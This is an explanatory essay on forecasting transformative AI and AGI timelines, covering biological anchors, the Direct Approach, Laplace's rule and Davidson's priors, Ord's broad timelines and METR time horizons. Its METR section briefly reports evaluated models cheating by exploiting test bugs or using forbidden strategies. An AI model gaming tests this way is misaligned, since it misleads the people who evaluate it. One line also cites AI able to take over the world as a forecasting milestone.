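Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a far more detailed prior in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her prior combines six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity, with a seventh possibility, that all six are too low.

| Hypothesis | What sets the training computation | Weight |
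|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome | a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, learning from hours or days at a time | 30% |
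| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, learning from months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The three neural-network hypotheses carry most of the weight. They assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed), ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

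F × H × K·P^α,

where F is operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. H is the "horizon", the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years plausible for H and called it her largest source of uncertainty. Since it is a plain multiplier, going from one second to three years adds eight orders of magnitude to the cost. The median requirement runs from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

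The anchors therefore come from biology, but choosing among them takes judgement. Cotra describes the weights as "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". When the hypotheses are ordered by how much computation they require, her median falls in the medium-horizon hypothesis. She gave 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less computation, but could see how someone else would put that total near one third. That person's median would move up to the evolution hypothesis. Cotra estimated that our ancestors' brains together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years.

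Cotra also adjusted for the failure of existing models to be transformative. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ operations and roughly a million dollars to train. She reasoned that companies would have spent far more if they had expected slightly more computation to produce a transformative model. She set the probability below 10²³ operations to zero, left probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged, and applied a steadily shrinking reduction in between. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis, 10% under the short-horizon one, and less than 5% under any other.

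Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The last figure could not have exceeded 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than the evolution hypothesis estimates. According to the same article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the article's author, Scott Alexander, credits Cotra's report with getting the scaling hypothesis right, the idea that AI would keep improving as training runs grew.

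### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Most of the argument over dates concerns the low end of the range, because companies will reach those training runs first. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude) examines that end with a thought experiment. He asks what researchers in 2020 could have built if they had suddenly had a trillion times as much computation, enough for training runs of about 10³⁵ operations, and how likely it is that some of what they built would have been transformative.

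The log-uniform prior from 10²³ to 10⁴³ implies a 60% probability that the requirement falls within the first twelve orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks through the possible projects and arrives at 90% has a different prior, even if they have never written it down. If that 90% is spread evenly over the twelve orders, each gets 7.5%, the first four together get 30%, and the median is about 5 × 10²⁹. With 50% instead, the first four get about 17% and the median is 10³⁵.

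The test is attractive because concrete projects are easier to picture than exponents, but the answer fixes only the 90% total over the twelve orders of magnitude. If the probability density rises steadily from zero across that range instead of being uniform, the first four orders get 10% instead of 30%, and the median is near 10³². Two people can therefore agree about the trillionfold increase and still differ by a factor of three on the probability that the next decade's training runs will be enough.

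### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the way language models improve, rather than from brains or genomes. The research group Epoch AI turned its method into a forecasting model called the Direct Approach.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Measurements on earlier models suggest that the loss follows a scaling law,

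L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because human text is partly unpredictable. The excess, L − E, is also the average evidence per token by which an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a human's. As it shrinks, the judge needs more text. An ideal judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.8/(L − E) tokens. Human judges are slower by some factor s. If a model can write k tokens, say the length of a scientific paper, before an expert human judge catches it, then Barnett and Besiroglu assume that it can do the work that the text represents. The converse does not hold, since a model could be competent and still easy to recognise, so the method gives an upper bound on the computation required.

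With Epoch AI's central values for the exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the excess loss falls only as the 0.154 power of training computation, so the computation required is proportional to (k/s)^6.5. A tenfold change in either k or s changes the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The next table gives the results for the central values and then for changes to one input at a time.

| Input | Where the value comes from | Operations required |
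|---|---|---|
| all central values | (k = 21,000 tokens, s = 53) | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| k = 5,600 tokens | average length of a scientific paper | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| s = 9.84 | 15th percentile of an internal poll | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| s = 290 | 85th percentile of the same poll | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| both exponents 0.05 lower | one standard deviation, as set by Epoch AI | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| both exponents 0.05 higher | one standard deviation, as set by Epoch AI | 8 × 10²⁹ |

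Epoch AI based its lognormal distributions for k and s on polls of its own staff. Together, these distributions give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, before accounting for uncertainty in the scaling law. Epoch AI used data to set the law's central values and to estimate the size of past training runs and the past growth of spending, hardware and algorithms. It also used polls to estimate how far progress on image recognition carries over to other kinds of AI, how fast specialised hardware will improve, and the point at which algorithmic progress runs out. Epoch AI calls its parameter choices for the requirement "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

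Measuring s would avoid some of this guesswork. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it. They consider being able to measure s an advantage over biological anchors, which nobody can check until the transformative system exists.

Because the method yields an upper bound, Epoch AI then moved the distribution down. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰, 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵, and the central value of 5 × 10³⁴ becomes about 10³². It is fair to lower an upper bound somewhat, but the argument doesn't determine by how much. A factor of one half would have lowered the central value to 7 × 10²⁹.

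### Three ways to count a failure

The Direct Approach, like Cotra's mixture, gave some probability to levels of computation that companies had already tried. Barnett and Besiroglu considered deleting everything below 10²⁵ operations, about the largest run at the time, but decided against it because the probability density would jump from zero to its full height at that point. If a run of 10²⁵ operations falls far short, that is also reason to doubt that 2 × 10²⁵ would be enough. They knew of no principled way to account for that doubt, so they built a model of it.

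One way to estimate how much computation transformative AI requires is to treat its arrival as a random event whose yearly rate grows with the size of training runs. If C₀ is the size at which the rate is one per year, the rate at size C is (C/C₀)^0.3. Epoch AI's version uses eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ operations, two years at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, all without success. The probability of no success in those eleven years is 0.2% if C₀ is 10²³, 22% if it is 10²⁵, 68% if it is 10²⁷ and 91% if it is 10²⁹. The freely chosen exponent of 0.3 controls how strongly these failures count against higher values of C₀.

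All three treatments work on the simple log-uniform prior from 10²³ to 10⁴³, with C₀ as the unknown in the last row.

| Treatment of past failures | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ | Median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 10³³ |
| delete everything below 10²⁵ | 22% | 10³⁴ |
| Cotra's fading discount | 19% | 10³⁴ |
| Epoch AI's random arrivals | 15% | 5 × 10³⁴ |

Whether the next four orders of magnitude become more or less probable after a failure depends on how one interprets it. They become more probable if the failure rules out only the amounts of computation already tried, but less probable if it also counts, less strongly, against amounts somewhat above those, because probability then shifts to still larger amounts.

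### From orders of magnitude to years

Computation grows roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can estimate the years remaining by dividing the orders of magnitude still needed by the orders gained per year. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which adjusts training computation for better algorithms by counting what an older algorithm would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders a year, based on work on image recognition. Spending on large training runs grew by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, which adds 0.1 to 0.4 orders a year. If hardware gives 30% more computation per dollar each year, that adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.6 to 0.9 orders a year.

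Starting from 10²⁵ operations in 2023, computation growing at those rates would reach 10³² operations in 8 to 11 years and 10³⁸ in 14 to 21 years. A difference of six orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore shifts the date by about a decade or less. A log-uniform prior over the 18 orders of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ becomes a uniform prior over the next 20 to 30 years.

This works only while the growth lasts. Epoch AI started from a largest training run of $61 million in 2023 and capped spending at a share of world output, with a median cap of about 0.14%, or $165 billion. At that cap, spending can grow by 3.4 orders of magnitude. The median polled limit on algorithmic progress is about 5 orders of magnitude. After both limits are reached, further growth comes only from better hardware and a growing world economy, and each additional order of magnitude takes much longer.

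The resulting distribution of dates is lopsided. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year for the first nine orders after 2023 and by 0.15 a year after that (the second rate is purely illustrative). The log-uniform prior over 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ then has its 10th percentile in 2025, its median in 2035 and its 90th percentile in 2083. Epoch AI's model has a similar shape, with a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. It gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, though Epoch AI warns that these are not its authors' overall views. The lower half of the prior on computation covers only a few years and the upper half covers most of a century, so a small shift of the prior near the middle can move the median date a long way.

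Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that most later models of this kind have central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent groups to run open sensitivity analyses on the influential models. Forecasters have also tried anchoring the requirement to the length of task a model can complete, an approach used mainly for coding.

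### Training computation in 2026

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, departed from this practice in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the kind of loss the Direct Approach relies on. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from the same post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes the later stages of training, and a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

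Cotra's scale counts operations performed with 2020 algorithms, so a run of 10²⁶ physical operations has to be converted before it is placed on the scale. Without the conversion, only three of the scale's twenty orders of magnitude would seem to have been covered since 2020. At 0.4 orders a year, six years of algorithmic progress turn 10²⁶ into about 2.5 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI's 80% interval for that rate, 0.24 to 0.78, gives a range of 3 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10³⁰. If runs of this size had failed to produce transformative AI, the log-uniform prior would put a probability of 26% to 32% on the next four orders, compared with 24% without the conversion. The bell curve is more sensitive, and converting at 0.4 orders a year raises its probability from 22% to 34%.

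The rate for converting a training run's operations into the equivalent number with 2020 algorithms depends on the size of the run, because many improvements to algorithms help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A conversion rate measured on small models would then understate the 2020 equivalent of a large run.

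Kaplan's data also bear on the Direct Approach, which infers ability from pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This supports Epoch AI's decision to treat its estimate as an upper bound, since a model can evidently become competent with less computation than it would need if it only learned to imitate human text more closely. The factor of 5/7 was a stand-in for how much less.

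The training runs of 2026 may not belong among the failures. Cotra could exclude 10²³ because a transformative model trained with that much computation would already have made someone a fortune. A model that is only months old has not had time to change the world economy, so the fact that it hasn't done so is weak evidence that its training run was too small.

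## Years until AGI, judged from the record of failure so far

The field of AI dates from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and building AGI was among its aims from the start. By the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 64 years and failed. A forecaster can estimate the years remaining from that record and a prior on how hard the problem is, without considering how much computation AGI needs or how well current systems perform. Because the record contains no successes, the estimate again depends mostly on the prior.

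### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His method carries over to AGI. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and put a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The mean of that posterior is the chance of success on the next trial:

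1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has not yet happened. The philosopher of science John Norton recounts that Laplace used the rule to set the odds for a bet. Recorded history covers 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million sunrises, so the odds that the sun will rise again are about 1.8 million to one.

The chance that the next m trials all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure, with the estimated chance of success lowered after each failure. Most terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where n is the number of failures so far. For 64 past failures and another 16 years, this is 65/81, or 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

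Davidson starts from this calculation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and then criticizes it. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay a human. Applying Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Nobody should have believed that, since ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year.

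The results also depend on the arbitrary length chosen for each trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. This dependence mostly fades with time. After 64 years of failure, monthly trials give a 20.0% chance of success in the next 16 years and yearly trials give 19.8%. The effect of the excessive initial optimism fades much more slowly and remains after 64 years.

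*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* illustrates the same fault with the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. By Laplace's rule, the tower had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year, and after 19 years it still had a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing in the next. The rule ignores everything else people know about buildings. According to the article, the rule is more acceptable for questions like how long Christianity will last, where two thousand years of survival are the main evidence.

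### A prior with a dial for difficulty

Davidson's remedy is to replace the uniform prior with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(v−1)·(1 − p)^(w−1). A forecaster who holds this prior behaves as if she had already seen v successes and w failures before the real trials began. These "virtual" observations need not be whole numbers. The chance of success on the first trial is f = v/(v + w). After n real failures it is v/(v + w + n), which can be rewritten as

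1/(1/f + n/v).

Laplace's rule has f = 1/2 and v = 1. Jeffreys's prior for a probability has v = 1/2 but the same f, so it has the same fault and gives AGI an 82% chance of arriving in the first ten years.

A forecaster has to supply four inputs. The first-trial probability f reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. The smaller the number of virtual successes v, the faster failure lowers the estimate. The other two inputs are the start date for counting failures and the definition of a trial. The results below use v = 1, yearly trials and a start in 1956.

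| First-trial probability f | Median wait, as seen in 1956 | Chance of 64 failures in a row | Chance of AGI in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 43% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 94% | 1.5% |

The third column gives the likelihood of the record under each prior. The record strongly favours f = 1/1000 over Laplace's prior, with a Bayes factor of 61. But the Bayes factor for 1/1000 is only 1.1 over 1/300 and 2.2 over 1/50, even though the forecasts from 1/50 and 1/1000 differ by a factor of eight. Someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years learns almost nothing from 64 years of failure, so their forecast of 1.5% comes almost entirely from their prior.

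The record does limit how high the forecast can go. With v = 1, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is at most 20% after 64 failures, however high f is set. Davidson therefore thinks past failure is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is imminent, but gives little reason to think it very unlikely within two decades.

To choose f, Davidson looked for classes of events that AGI might belong to. One is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and after adjusting for the failures the list omits, takes 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. A second class is technologies that transform work and society, which have been so rare that f should be below about 1/130. A third is notable mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of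 being solved in any given year. The data on conjectures are the best of the three but probably the least relevant. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

The value of v matters less. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/1100 when v is 0.1, 1/200 when v is 1, and 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson found the drop too large when v is 0.1 and too small when v is 10, and preferred a v between 0.5 and 1. Raising v from 0.5 to 1 raises the 16-year forecast from 6.4% to 8.9% if f is 1/100, and from 1.4% to 1.5% if f is 1/1000.

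How much an early starting date lowers the forecast depends on how earlier years are weighted. People have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began, and counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial cuts the forecast to about 0.2% for any f in the range. But an attempt in the Bronze Age was much less likely to succeed than one in 1990. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With that weighting, even Laplace's f of 1/2 gives a forecast of between 5% and 7%.

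### Years, researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. The obvious alternative is to count each year of one researcher's work as a trial. With Laplace's f, this gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, because most of the work done by then will be work that hasn't happened yet. Davidson rejects this definition because it assumes no diminishing returns. A forecaster who used it would be as hopeful as ever about the next year, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing research had failed to produce AGI.

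Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. This suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, because every tenfold increase in research then involves the same number of trials. If research grows at a constant rate, the number of trials per year is constant. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. If the calendar-year figures describe a field growing at 4.3%, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in that field. The 64 failures become about 159 and the next 16 years become about 40 trials, so with f = 1/300 the forecast rises from 4% to 8%.

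The third definition counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial. For this definition, Davidson averaged results across four methods and two forecasts of spending. Two of the methods start counting only when a training run could match about two weeks of a human brain's computation, so they include hardly any past failures. One of them is a log-uniform prior from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ operations, with 20% of the probability reserved for higher values. Under this prior, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 15% if the largest run costs $100 million by then and 29% if it costs $100 billion. A failure raises the probability of success in the next order of magnitude under a log-uniform prior, but lowers the probability of success in the next trial under the beta prior.

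Davidson's published figures for the chance of AGI by 2036 are these.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start is 2000 in the first two rows, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy hardware as powerful as a brain. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It gives the three definitions equal initial weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusts these weights for the failure to date. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median beyond 2100, and stresses how much depends on the choice of reference classes.

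### Objections to the trials

An academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability distribution. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of one half, even though the first person knows much more about the coin. The reviewer would instead keep a set of distributions, each with a weight, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

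Davidson replied with an example in which the two approaches disagree. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. Someone who minimises the maximum regret does invest, because that maximum is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing. Davidson had chosen the simplest analysis as a starting point, and pointed out that comparing decision rules would have required a list of possible actions and their values.

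The beta prior captures part of the difference between the two coins. Both forecasters have f = 1/2, but the one who knows that the coin is fair has an enormous v and learns nothing from a run of tails. The prior cannot capture doubt about whether f and v are right. Davidson handles that doubt by averaging over several values, and the reviewer argues that the average hides how far apart those values were.

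Other critics reject the model outright, because it gives 1957 as good a chance of producing AGI as any later year. They compare AGI to the electric light bulb, which ancient Greek inventors could not have made even with centuries of trying. The chance of success stayed at zero until the materials and the theory existed, and then rose steeply. On this view there is no "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Defenders of the model answer that Thomas Edison found a workable filament by testing thousands of materials, each with roughly the same small chance of success. The critics reply that Edison's tests came at the end of nearly a century of work on incandescent lighting, so a constant chance during those tests is little evidence of a constant chance over the whole century.

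Davidson concedes that the constant chance is unrealistic but doubts that it matters much. One can choose f by deciding how likely success seemed within a century, rather than by picturing a first trial. A 25% chance corresponds to f = 1/300. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that the chance starts near zero and rises. With the 100-year chance held at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the 16-year forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. These models agree closely because none of them includes information about how many achievements remain. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements remained after 64 years, even Laplace's generous 20% for each would leave only a 0.8% chance of completing all three by 2036.

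That last figure is the strongest support for the critics. A forecaster who knows nothing about the field's progress will get similar results whether they assume one steep threshold or many small ones, but a little knowledge of that progress can change the forecast by more than a factor of ten.

### Waiting times without trials

Time is continuous, so one can drop the trials and suppose that AGI arrives at an unknown constant rate λ per year. The probability of no success in t years is then e^(−λt). The counterpart of the beta prior is a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(v−1)·e^(−bλ). Its shape v plays the same role as before, and b is a number of virtual years of failure. After t real years without success, the posterior is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b, and the chance of no success for a further s years is

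((b + t)/(b + t + s))^v.

With v = 1 and b = 300, this gives the same 4.2% chance of success as f = 1/300. If the forecaster adds no virtual years, b is zero and the formula reduces to (t/(t + s))^v. For t = 64 and s = 16, the chance of success is 20% if v is 1, 11% if v is 0.5, and 2% if v is 0.1.

As v approaches zero, so does the chance of AGI within any finite time. At v = 0 the prior is the scale-invariant one, 1/λ, which gives no forecast because the posterior is not a probability distribution. Sixty-four years of failure rule out high rates but leave infinite weight on rates near zero.

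The difficulty is the same as with the origin of life, and people usually get around it the same way, by setting a lowest rate of success. If that rate is one success per thousand years, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 9%. The chance falls to 2.5% if the lowest rate is one per million years, and to 1% if it is one per trillion. We can't use the record to choose among these lowest rates, because none of them would have made success likely by 2020.

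Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade, and 52% if a trial is a year. Sevilla and Erdil adopted the 1/λ prior to remove this dependence. After S events in t years, this prior gives a (t/(t + s))^S chance of no events in the next s years, which is sensible as long as S is at least 1.

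For an event that has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success, which gives t/(t + s). They also derive this formula by dividing time into ever shorter trials under Laplace's rule, and from a simple form of Solomonoff induction, which favours explanations that a short computer program can express. They acknowledge that the extra success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. For AGI, the rule gives 20%, the same as Laplace's original rule. Making the rule independent of the unit of time therefore resolves the less serious of Davidson's two complaints, but not the more serious one.

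### The Lindy effect

Under the formula t/(t + s), the median remaining wait always equals the time already spent waiting. Sixty-four years of failure up to 2020 imply a median date of 2084, and if AGI had not arrived by then, the median would move to 2212. This is an instance of the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can occur without anything becoming more durable with age. A radioactive atom of an unknown kind has a constant chance of decaying each second, yet the longer it survives, the longer an observer should expect it to last, because survival is evidence that the atom belongs to a stable kind. Likewise, each year of failure to build AGI can lengthen the expected wait even if AGI is not getting harder, because the failure is evidence that it was hard all along. J. Richard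 Gott reached the same formula by assuming that we observe a thing at a random moment in its existence.

Under t/(t + s), the total wait has a Pareto distribution with a = 1, so its mean is infinite. For other values of v, the median remaining wait is t·(2^(1/v) − 1), or three times the elapsed time if v is 0.5. Ord notes that the effect depends on rates arbitrarily close to zero being possible. If the rate certainly exceeds some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential, and further waiting no longer lengthens the expected delay.

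Ord's mathematics also covers a chance that rises over time, as the critics of constant trials wanted. Suppose the yearly chance grows as t^β, with a uniform prior on its overall scale. After a long wait t, the chance of a further s years without success is (t/(t + s))^(β+1). The chance of AGI in the 16 years after 2020 is 20% if the yearly chance is constant (β = 0), 36% if it grows in proportion to the time spent (β = 1), and 49% if it grows with the square of the time (β = 2). If it grows exponentially, the distribution of waiting times no longer has a long tail. Assumptions about how the field progresses can therefore matter as much as the prior on difficulty, at least for someone whose initial prior is as optimistic as Laplace's.

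### Broad timelines

By the end of 2026, Davidson's formula includes six more failures, unless current systems already qualify as AGI, as some people believe. With yearly trials and f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, partly because fewer years remain. Forecasters, by contrast, now expect AGI sooner. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The forecasters were responding to what AI systems had learned to do, which Davidson's method deliberately leaves out. The method gives a starting estimate for someone who knows only the field's budget since 1956 and its failure to produce AGI, so by 2026 it omits most of the relevant evidence.

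That evidence has not produced agreement on a date. In March 2026 Toby Ord argued that people should respond to lasting disagreement among the well-informed by adopting a wide distribution, which he calls "broad timelines", rather than choosing between the short and long camps. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and able to double the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

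Such a distribution is strongly skewed to the right, and Ord finds the same shape in forecasts with very different medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting fast AI progress, gives 2028 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he puts only a 27% chance on it arriving by then. His median is 2030 and his 80% range extends past 2050, so quoting any one of these years as "his timeline" would be misleading.

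Ord's range resembles the one given by the waiting-time formula. A distribution of the form t/(t + s) with a median of 12 years has an 80% range from 1.3 to 108 years. Its upper end is close to Ord's, though the distribution gives more probability to the next two or three years. A forecaster who used the time-invariant Laplace rule but counted failures from 2014 would get much the same long tail, whereas one who counted from 1956 would have a median wait of 70 years. Moving the starting date is a crude way to account for the evidence that AI research changed character in the 2010s.

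Some critics accept that the distribution should be wide but think it should be shifted toward earlier dates. One gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and says that accounting for other experts' views barely changes this estimate. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI, which is a different milestone, within five years. The gap matters for planning. If a book needs five years to have an effect and transformative AI would make it useless, it keeps about 80% of its expected value on Ord's estimate, but only about half if the critic's 50% also applies to transformative AI.

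Others object that the milestone is vague. AI might become able to take over the world years before or after it doubles the pace of research, so the distribution may be wide partly because it doesn't specify which event is being forecast. Ord answers that a sharper milestone, such as replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on how hard the last 1% are to automate, which has little bearing on when people need to be ready.

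The critics who favour shorter timelines also argue that most people should plan for an early arrival even if a late one is quite likely. They think an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that work to prepare for it is easier to target and usually still useful if AI takes longer. Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks specialists in AI risk may already be neglecting projects that take five or ten years to produce results.

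## The task length at which AI could take over coding

The time horizon is the best-known measure, for software work, of the abilities that Davidson's method leaves out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. It measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, so forecasters extend the trend to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows what horizon that would require, and plausible answers run from one working month to a hundred working years, a range of about three orders of magnitude.

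### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve, fitted to the results, predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of t, the curve is

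P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

The 50% horizon is h, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and b determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, which many forecasts use, is h·4^(−1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so they are closer to a freelancer's times than to an experienced employee's.

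Time horizons became hard to measure in 2026 because the tasks were too short for the newest models. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them at least eight hours long, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of 16 hours or more. METR came to consider any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how to score cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. Metavert gives the horizon as 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

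METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite now includes much longer tasks. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

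The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current growth rate, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

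### The distance to an unobserved threshold

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when an AI company will have what it calls an Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years.

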